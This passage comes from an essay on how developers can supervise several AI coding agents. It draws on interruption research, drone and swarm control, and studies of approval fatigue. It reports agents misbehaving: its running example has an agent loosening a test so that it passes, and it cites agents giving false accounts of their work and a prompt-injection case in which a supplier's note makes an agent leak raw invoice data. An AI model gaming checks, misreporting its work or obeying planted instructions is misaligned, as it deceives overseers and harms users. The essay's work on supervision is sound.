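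Programmers take far longer to resume work than people in the laboratory studies did. alexriosme's *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale* cites an analysis by Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber of more than 10,000 programming sessions. Programmers typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after an interruption, and they did so without first looking through other parts of the code in only 7% of sessions. The laboratory studies measured how long people take to recall one next action, while these programmers also had to rebuild their understanding of the code. A developer answering an agent's short question should need much less than 10 minutes, but one who returns to a half-finished review may well need that long.

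### Change blindness

People are bad at noticing changes, which psychologists call change blindness. In a typical experiment, a viewer sees two pictures of the same scene with one prominent difference. Even a brief blank screen between the pictures makes the difference hard to find, because it hides the flicker that would otherwise draw the viewer's attention. A supervisor who looks away during an interruption misses that flicker too, so changes on the display are hard to find afterwards.

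In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), 35 people monitored about 50 simulated aircraft near a warship. They had to report significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards the ship or suddenly losing altitude. In each 15-minute session, the screen went blank three times for 30 seconds and twice for 2 minutes while the aircraft kept moving. People with only the ordinary map missed as many as 48% of the changes that happened during interruptions, and missed 30% of those that happened while they were watching.

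To find a change without help, a person has to compare the present situation with their memory of the earlier one, and that memory usually lacks detail. St. John and Smallman note that people also overestimate how well they can detect changes, which may be why designers so often provide no help.

The current state of an agent's work can look normal. A developer who opens the totals test and sees that it allows a 10% error has no reason to suspect that the limit was 1% an hour ago. Version control can show how a file has changed, but it doesn't record a change of plan or an email the agent has sent.

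### Replay or a log of changes

One remedy is to replay what the supervisor missed. St. John and colleagues compared replay with several other aids, giving each to a different group of seven people. The replay ran at 20 times normal speed, so a 2-minute interruption took 6 seconds to watch. Another group had CHEX (Change History Explicit), a table in which the software listed each significant change with its time, the aircraft and a short description. Clicking a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

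| Aid | Seconds to report a change made during an interruption | Seconds to report a change made while watching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 17 |
| Replay | 32 | 22 |
| Log of changes (CHEX) | 10 | 1 |

People with the log reported every change, while those with replay reported only half. Replay users had to spot each change themselves, and watching the replay took time. They still used it more than 30 times per session and showed no sign of giving up on it, so frequent use of a recovery aid is poor evidence that it works well.

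A fourth group saw a red triangle beside each aircraft that had changed. They missed few changes but made the most errors of any group, because they often had to guess what had changed. A dot beside an agent's name also shows that something has changed without showing what.

The log had an advantage that an agent dashboard will lack. The researchers had defined in advance which changes mattered, and the software could detect all of them. A log of an agent's work will omit some important changes and list many trivial ones.

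Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to combine the strengths of a log and a replay for people supervising four drones. They added a timeline with an icon for each event. In one version, clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. The other version could also play a stretch of time at about 10 times normal speed. Nine students used one of the two versions or neither, and left the room six times for about two minutes to do another task.

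Students with a timeline detected 90% of events, compared with 75% for those who had a message list but no timeline. Recovery times did not differ significantly. Scott and colleagues report a significant gain in the accuracy of simple decisions, but the p-value of 0.102 is just above their lenient threshold of 0.1. The study had only nine participants, so its observations of how people used the timeline are more useful than these comparisons. Participants relied on the icons for targets and threats, which bore directly on the mission, and several found the timeline cluttered. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events that matter to the supervisor's goals.

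The study also included a situation in which a good decision required knowing the history as well as the present state. A danger area had appeared on a drone's route. The map showed where it was, but only the history showed that it was moving south, which made the northern detour better. Similarly, a developer may see that all of an agent's tests pass, but only the history shows that one passed just after the agent loosened it.

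Later evidence for timelines is more favourable. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014) tested a timeline with people acting as commanders supervising a team of drone operators. They found that it made recovery from interruptions faster and more accurate.

### The position-relief briefing

Air traffic controllers routinely pass a complex situation from one person to another when they change places. The FAA's order for controllers sets out a procedure for this, the position-relief briefing, because relying on memory alone causes problems. It has four steps:

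1. The incoming controller reads the status displays, watches the traffic and listens to the radio.
2. The outgoing controller works through a checklist aloud, covering matters such as weather, equipment faults and unusual activities, then describes the traffic. The incoming controller asks questions.
3. The incoming controller states that they have taken responsibility.
4. The incoming controller checks the information again, while the outgoing one stays for a while to watch and correct any omissions.

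Safety specialists have often observed that controllers make errors soon after a handover, possibly because the new controller's picture of the traffic is still incomplete. But error counts alone can make this period look riskier than it is. Every turn at the radar includes a first ten minutes, while only the longer turns last more than fifty, so early errors would be common even if the risk never changed.

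A checklist can also fail if something interrupts it. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit working through their preflight checklist when a controller radioed new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

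A developer's case differs because the same person leaves and comes back, and the agent may keep working in between. The developer can still write a short briefing before leaving, such as "next: compare the totals with last month's report". Some of the programmers in Parnin and Rugaber's study left a deliberate error in their code so that nobody could mistake unfinished work for finished work. A dashboard could do this more safely by marking the changes the developer has not reviewed. As in the fourth step, the developer could also stay with an agent for its first few actions after a reply, to check that it is acting on the reply as intended.

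### What a return view should hold

A return view is what the developer sees when they open an agent's window after time away. It should put the pending question first, followed by the changes since the last visit, the decisions and the reasons for them, and a link to the raw record. The table shows how this might look for the slow-report agent.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Pending question | "The report now loads in 3 seconds. May I store yesterday's totals to get below 2?" No other task depends on the answer. |
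| Changes since your last visit, 40 minutes ago | Permitted error in the totals test raised from 1% to 10%. New database index. Six other files edited. |
| Decisions and reasons | You: no stored totals, because the figures must be current. Agent: loosened the test; reason given, "rounding differences". |
| Raw record | Links to the changed lines, the commands and the full conversation. |

The question comes first because it helps the developer judge which other details matter. But a developer who answered immediately would not learn about the test, and might agree to store the totals, which would contradict an earlier decision. It would be sensible to put the reply box below the decisions, so that the developer comes to the relevant facts first.

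The list of changes should cover the whole period since the developer last reviewed the work, which may be much longer than the time since the agent's last message. Changes that affect the goal should come first, and routine edits can stay collapsed. St. John and Smallman found a similar result in a simulated mission, where showing new messages immediately and hiding older ones worked better than making people open every message.

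A program can copy the developer's decisions directly from their instructions. Only the agent can supply the reasons for its choices, so the view should label those reasons as the agent's account. The links serve the same purpose as clicking a row in CHEX, which took people from the description of a change to the aircraft.

The goal can stay in the heading, above the note the developer wrote before leaving. Both should stay in a fixed position. Ratwani and Trafton (2008) found that people use spatial memory to return close to where they stopped, and Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that changing the visual cues during an interruption made a task harder to resume. The dashboard should therefore restore the open file and scroll position, and keep each agent's window in the same place even if a separate list ranks the agents by urgency.

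This design is inferred from experiments on aircraft, drones and simple computer tasks. A team could test it by pausing several agents, sending developers away for half an hour, and timing how long they take to answer correctly with and without the view. The team could also compare the view with ParallelPilot's session summaries.

### Four ways to time an interruption

In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) imagines an operator who is guiding a drone while eight software agents look for news that affects its mission. With immediate interruption, an agent that finds something makes the operator stop and deal with it. With negotiated interruption, the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look. With mediated interruption, another program decides when to interrupt. With scheduled interruption, the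 agents may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

To compare the four, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. In each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 59 people jumped and 80 small matching puzzles interrupted the game. Each puzzle hid the game, which kept running.

| Method | How it worked | Result |
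|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Each puzzle appeared at once | Puzzles done most promptly, but with the most mistakes and the most switching |
| Negotiated | A brief flash; the player chose when to switch | Most jumpers saved, but players put off puzzles and left more undone than with immediate interruption |
| Mediated | Software usually waited until few people were falling | Mostly middling results; about as many puzzles completed as with immediate interruption |
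| Scheduled | Puzzles appeared every 25 seconds | Least switching, but fewest jumpers saved, and many puzzles late or undone |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is best overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small delays matter. Of the 35 people who gave a valid ranking, 17 preferred negotiation and 5 put it last, so a dashboard should let people change the interruption method.

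Some of these results would probably be different for a developer. Scheduled interruptions did badly in the game partly because people kept falling while the player worked through a batch of puzzles. A developer's half-read code stays as it was during an interruption, so this problem largely disappears. But the extra switching caused by immediate interruption should be harder on a developer, because every switch between agents requires background knowledge and the puzzles required none. Immediate interruption is therefore best kept for actions that nobody can undo, and negotiation is better for most other requests.

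Even a short delay can help if it moves the interruption to a natural break. alexriosme cites a 2006 experiment by Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan in which people made twice as many errors when an interruption came in the middle of a task as when it came between tasks. A developer can avoid mid-task interruptions by turning off completion notices and opening the queue after finishing a review.

### Batching requests and the cost of idle agents

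Batching means collecting requests and handling them together. It gives the developer longer stretches of uninterrupted time, but agents waiting for a reply stay idle until the next batch.

Suppose a developer has four agents, each of which works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help. The developer also has their own work, and needs 10 minutes to get back into it after each interruption. For the case where the developer responds to each agent as it stops, the table assumes the stops are timed so that no agent has to queue.

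| When the developer helps | Total agent work per hour | Developer's other time per hour | Useful part of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each agent stops | 200 minutes | 20 minutes, in ten pieces | 0 |
| Every 30 minutes | 160 minutes | 28 minutes, in two pieces | 8 minutes |
| Every 60 minutes | 80 minutes | 44 minutes, in one piece | 34 minutes |

Agents get a fifth less work done with half-hourly batches, and the developer gains little. With hourly batches they get three-fifths less done, but the developer has more than half an hour for concentrated work. The better choice depends on how valuable that time is and whether other people or agents are waiting for the results. A developer whose only job is to supervise the agents gains less from batching.

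Longer tasks reduce agents' idle time. If each agent could work for 56 minutes before needing help, hourly batches would leave none idle. alexriosme similarly argues for running two agents on long, well-specified tasks instead of five on short ones. But the dashboard still has to check for drift between batches.

Grouping requests by subject saves more time, because the developer has to recall only once how each part of the program works. Checking the whole queue at regular times also helps the developer catch requests they had missed. Missed requests caused the most waiting time for Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators.

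Requests can follow different timetables. The finished page layout can wait for the next batch, but the question about customer records is holding up other work, so the developer should answer it at the next natural break.

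## Commanding groups instead of individual agents

A developer who batches requests still instructs and answers each agent separately. With 20 agents, it may be better to command them as a group, by describing the whole job and having software assign each part to an agent.

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two styles of management. In sequencing, the operator instructs one robot, then moves on to the next. In the playbook style, the operator chooses a prepared plan, or play, picks the robots to carry it out, and steps in when something fails. The fan-out equation describes sequencing, and would have to count groups instead of robots to describe playbook control.

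Suppose a developer has 20 agents to update a shared library in 60 small programs. Half the updates raise a question, but there are only six distinct questions.

| Decisions for the developer | Individual control | Group control |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning and describing the work | 60 | 1 |
| Answering questions | 30 | 6 |
| Accepting results | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 67 |

Almost all the decisions left under group control are about accepting results. If the developer accepts the whole job from one summary, the total falls to 8, but nobody has looked at the separate programs. The savings also depend on the tasks being alike, so a shared command would save little for the four agents in the opening example.

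Direct comparisons favour giving tasks to a group over commanding each agent. In one comparison, operators either assigned tasks to each unmanned vehicle or gave the whole group a list to divide up. Groups given a list performed better, and their performance declined less as workload rose. However, Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning software usually considers only the factors its designers chose and gives them fixed weights. An operator who learns that one target has become urgent needs a way to change those weights.

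### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried group control outdoors in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's results from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Drones and small ground vehicles searched a mock town for markers that represented intelligence, explosives and hostile people. Some markers could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it. The commander could not see the robots directly and used a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town.

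Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan made up of "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, which the commander launched in phases. As information came in, the commander could add new tactics and assign them to individual robots or a group, or let a program called the dispatcher choose the robots. The dispatcher picked nearby robots with the right equipment, and each robot planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

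Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The commander couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the visual workload estimate came from a model of a different job, supervising a single drone. Together, the five estimates gave an overall score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

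Of 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377 (3%) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

A third of the overload scores came from one shift, when official visitors were watching and the commander tried to launch all 91 real robots at once. Robots blocked each other's paths, and the commander issued extra commands to free them instead of waiting for them to free themselves. During the visit, 16% of scores were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest continuous period of overload that day, 3 minutes 35 seconds, came after the visitors had left, while the commander was working out how many robots were still active, disabled or in need of a new battery. The longest overall came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and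 the commander was trying to get simulated robots to respond.

The number of robots explains little of this. One commander's workload scores showed overload 0.5% of the time during a shift with around 90 real robots, but 9% of the time during a shift with only 26 simulated ones. The comparison is rough, because the speech sensor was missing during the second shift and the team substituted a standard value. But the commanders' accounts also suggest that numbers were not the main problem. Both said that choosing individual robots added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to tell real robots from simulated ones, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered staff in the launch area. That commander then had to choose robots by hand, which group control was supposed to make unnecessary.

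The claim that one person commanded 100 robots also needs some qualification. On the main measurement days, the commander had 81 to 93 real robots. The rest were simulated and could not block each other. The largest deployment, with 140 real robots, had two commanders. Only two people served as commander, and both had spent four years developing the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Other staff changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatcher, revived drones and told the commander which tactics to launch.

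The workload scores are uncertain too. Adams and colleagues think stress inflated the physical workload scores, because it raises heart rate even in someone who is hardly moving. The exercise did not include individual control for comparison, but it is good evidence that an expert with a support crew can command a large group for hours with only short periods of overload. A developer who is new to group control, and who also has to repair the test server and renew the agents' passwords, will probably manage fewer agents.

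### How people use group commands

People sometimes switch to group control without any tool for it. In one experiment that Goodrich and colleagues describe, 23 people guided three robots to goals in mazes. When they had to steer at least two robots by hand in the most complex maze, they didn't have time to attend to each robot in turn. Yet they finished faster than predicted by a model that assumed they handled the robots one at a time. They had switched to a "zone defense", in which they spread the robots out, sent the closest one to each new goal and ignored distant goals. A dashboard should therefore let a person switch between individual and group commands as the workload changes.

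In another experiment, 11 people used three robots to chase three opponents. Tagging an opponent required two robots close to it, and a puzzle game interrupted people at random. Some versions had a command that moved the whole team to a chosen place. When the robots stopped on arrival, very few people used the command, and those who did got poor results while busy with the puzzle. More people used it when the robots went on to search or chase by themselves. A group command saves little attention if the members then wait for individual instructions.

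Another experiment compared ways of adjusting a play. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to reach their targets at coordinated times while minimizing their exposure to danger. One display showed the routes and let people change one robot's path, and software then adjusted the others. The other displays let people choose arrival times or levels of risk and left the routes to the software. People who adjusted routes reported a higher workload and produced riskier plans. The route display was quicker only when some areas were off limits.

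For a group of coding agents, this suggests adjusting the terms of the whole job, such as the deadline or which files the agents may change, before rewriting one agent's plan. The supervisor should still have access to individual plans, since a problem may affect only one agent.

### When a group needs time to settle

A group of robots can do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after a command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. The concept of neglect time doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that robots do worse without attention.

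For example, three robots in a row might receive the command "go east". Their compasses are poor, so one outer robot heads 60 degrees too far left and the other 60 degrees too far right, while the middle one heads east. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours', so the outer robots' errors fall to 30 degrees, then 15, then 7.5. If the operator sends a new command after four seconds, the robots misread that too, and the outer robots' errors return to 60 degrees. An operator who keeps correcting the group may therefore never see it move together.

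In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots that followed a rule of this kind. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together. In some sessions, commands and position reports each took ten seconds to arrive.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay, with predicted positions |
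|---|---|---|---|
| Commands per session | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the group | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait, which kept the robots closer together. Keeping the group together did not guarantee a better search, though, and people found fewer targets because they were steering with old information. When the display predicted where the robots would be, people still gave fewer commands and found almost as many targets as without a delay.

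*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematical systems and showed how to calculate the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to that moment, especially if the display shows how closely the robots agree with one another. However, *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) notes that people almost always intervene too early.

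Studies of AI agents give less reason to wait before interrupting. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents partway through 165 web tasks to change the request. When the change added a requirement, the best of six models succeeded on 70 tasks it would otherwise have failed, and failed one it would otherwise have completed. No model lost more than five tasks this way. The gains are unsurprising because a correct answer depended on the new requirement, but the interruption itself rarely did harm. Waiting can reduce performance. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found that it fell by up to 60% when new information arrived late in a model's reasoning.

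Both studies tested single models rather than groups, and newer models may cope better. Still, a developer who spots a mistake in a group's instructions should correct it immediately. Neglect benevolence is more likely to matter for a series of small changes. If the developer changes the required date format twice in five minutes, some agents may still be following the first change when others receive the second, and their programs will then be unable to exchange data. Combining minor changes and sending them once would be better. A line such as "14 of 20 agents have the new instructions" would show whether the last change had reached every agent, much as the robot display showed agreement.

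### Agents that direct other agents

The OFFSET dispatcher matched robots to tactics by equipment and location. In many AI systems, a lead agent, or orchestrator, does this job. It breaks a goal into parts, gives them to other agents and combines the results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls splitting tasks across agents the dominant way to go beyond a single agent. In the system that *AOrchestra* (2026) presents, the lead agent can only delegate work and declare the job finished. Each worker agent typically returns a short summary, relevant files and any error messages.

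The developer can give instructions and ask about progress in one place. The lead agent can answer a repeated question once and reassign work when an agent fails. It can also save the developer a lot of reading. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes subagents that search through potentially irrelevant material and return only the essential information.

But the developer then depends on the agents' judgement of what is essential. An agent that loosened a test may not tell the lead agent. Even if it does, the lead agent may leave this out and report only that 59 of 60 programs are finished and 99% of tests pass. Both figures could be correct even if the loosened test misses a serious fault in one program.

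A lead agent can also miss conflicts between the workers whose outputs it combines, as *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) notes. For example, two agents may store dates in different formats and each truthfully report that its own tests pass.

*SemaClaw* (2026) warns that the lead agent's own mistakes reach all the workers before anyone can detect them. If the job fails, someone has to reconstruct the whole chain of reasoning to learn whether the lead agent divided the work badly, a worker made a mistake, or information got lost between them.

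Suppose each of 20 workers has a 5% chance of spoiling its part of a job. On average, one part in each job will be bad. If the workers are perfect but the lead agent has a 5% chance of giving them all a wrong instruction, the average is the same, but 19 jobs in 20 are flawless and every part of the other is bad. A developer who checks three parts at random has only a 15% chance of finding a single bad part, but will almost certainly find an error that affects them all. It therefore makes sense to inspect a few early results before the lead agent hands out the rest of the work. Finding a single bad part, however, requires a display that highlights unusual members of the group.

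A model that works well alone may not work well under a lead agent. In pilot tests for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), models that could review code on their own sometimes read it less faithfully as part of a group. Teams should test agents in the arrangement they intend to use.

### From the group to the member

The OFFSET interface let the commander inspect individual robots within a group. Robots working on the same tactic had the same colour, and pointing at a tactic highlighted its robots. Pointing at one robot showed its battery level, radio link, current task and planned route. The commander had trouble working out which robots were active or disabled, which suggests that the group view should also show how many robots are in each state.

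For agents, the top line might read "20 agents: 15 working, 3 finished, 1 waiting for you, 1 has loosened a test". Counts are better than an average because one serious exception stays visible however large the group is. Clicking a count would list the agents in it, and clicking an agent would open its return view. The counts should come from the workers' logs, not the lead agent's report.

Each claim in the lead agent's summary should also link to the evidence itself. For "all tests pass", that means the test results and any changes to the tests. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a lead agent that answers a mine dispatcher's questions and, for each answer, cites the record of the agents it called. This record shows where an answer came from, but the lead agent may still have misreported what it received.

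The developer should also be able to pause or correct one agent without stopping the group. The dashboard would have to tell the lead agent when this happens. Otherwise, the lead agent might treat the paused agent as failed and give its task, with the same faulty instructions, to another worker.

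## Checking and approving what agents do

A developer can notice in a second that an agent has finished, but judging its work may take half an hour, because the developer has to read the changes, run the program and compare the result with what the task required. A dashboard can make it almost effortless to see which agents have finished, but the developer still has to do most of the checking.

Checking also reduces fan-out. One person can run six agents that each work for 20 minutes and then need 4 minutes of help (20/4 + 1), but only three if each stretch of work also takes 6 minutes to check (20/10 + 1). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying an assistant's code suggestions, which are much shorter than an agent's work.

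Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents working out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer was two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to reach it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 29 minutes to read them all.

Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. An agent's figures fell within the accepted margin, so the researchers first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found it had used a single fly, which happened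 to move at close to the average speed, to represent the whole group.

Quick checks have similar limits. For a task about leg movements, the lead researcher looked at a graph that should show a walking fly's left and right legs moving alternately. If it doesn't, something is badly wrong. But the graph can still look normal when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen if an agent overlooks that some programming languages count from zero and others from one. These cases show that a developer has to decide in advance which parts of the method matter, but they come from one laboratory, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

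### Automation complacency

People tend to monitor automation too little when it usually works, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automation for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

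They also reviewed automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out. Neither training nor instructions prevented it, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

These experiments predate AI agents, but a developer supervising four agents is in the situation that produces complacency. A year of experience with agents won't necessarily solve this, nor will a banner reminding the developer to check carefully. Reducing the number of things the developer has to check at once is more promising.

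### A clearer view and more confidence

Another approach is to make an agent's work easier to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operated a web browser and displayed its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three people noticed.

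The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. With a flowchart of the steps, people recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can hide a mistake in one of them.

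For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around that list. It marked whether the agent had met each requirement and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, with about five minutes for each answer. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
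| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer good answers. The time saved on catching errors was medium-sized (Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d*, was −0.65), but with so few people the true saving could be zero. The increase in confidence among people who missed an error was larger (0.85).

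The false confidence may have arisen because the researchers based the marks, which they wrote by hand, on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met therefore got a green tick. Ticks based on independent evidence might work better, but the study didn't test them. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. A team testing a new dashboard should count the errors people catch, because speed and confidence can both improve while that number stays the same.

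### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Even careful users could approve that many prompts, because nearly all the commands are probably harmless, just as most alerts are false when real problems are rare.

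Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the drop may partly reflect differences between testers, since people who approve quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

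The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it supported the company's decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that people would have to be far more careful at work for prompts to offer much protection.

Smaller studies had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

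The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned prompts off, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

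A dashboard shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. If a developer clicks "allow" 30 times in an afternoon, those clicks are weak evidence that the next action is safe.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users rely less on manual approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting.

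That is plausible, but the data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user already had enough help. Interrupting also works only if someone is watching, and a developer with four agents usually watches only one at a time. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help a person who can't tell when to press it.

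### Whether supervision wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. When most requests are routine, people answer them by habit and have trouble switching to careful reasoning for the rare one that matters. Over months, they also get less practice at the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, writing that operators become less prepared to take over as a system does more.

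Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of a model. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which would weaken supervision further.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise in advance. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary, but argue that organisations also have to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and keep up their skills.

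The evidence is uneven. The experiment with permission prompts supports a decline within a session. The evidence for lasting harm comes from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use and from workers' own accounts, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. A developer can guard against losing skill fairly easily by doing some tasks without an agent, and this would help even if part of the argument is wrong.

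### Serious failures may be the hardest to notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected failures that users hadn't expected when they delegated work. They sorted 6,623 reported failures from 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 categories. Then 73 experienced users each read scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious and how noticeable each failure would be.

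People tended to rate the more serious categories of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing security controls was rated the most serious, while excessive flattery was rated much easier to notice. These ratings measure what users expect, and nobody tested whether they would have caught the failures. But the pattern fits the opening example, in which the loosened test was the hardest problem to notice.

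In 10.3% of the reported failures, agents gave a false account of their actions, such as claiming to have updated a file they hadn't touched. A dashboard should therefore base the status it shows on records that agents cannot edit.

### Showing what an action would do

A permission prompt usually describes only the next step, and that step may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

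Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts. The fullest prompt quoted the user's original instruction and stated the consequence, for example that the attachment contained raw rows and would go to the auditor. A separate monitor supplied the facts from its own records.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
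|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information appeared to help further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Workload rose from 27 on the raw TLX with the short description to 43–44 with the two fullest prompts. People using the best prompt still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. They would probably do worse in ordinary use, where one request in hundreds is unsafe.

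These prompts therefore suit a small number of important decisions. They would be wasted on routine commands, since people would soon stop reading them.

### Approving by reversibility and stakes

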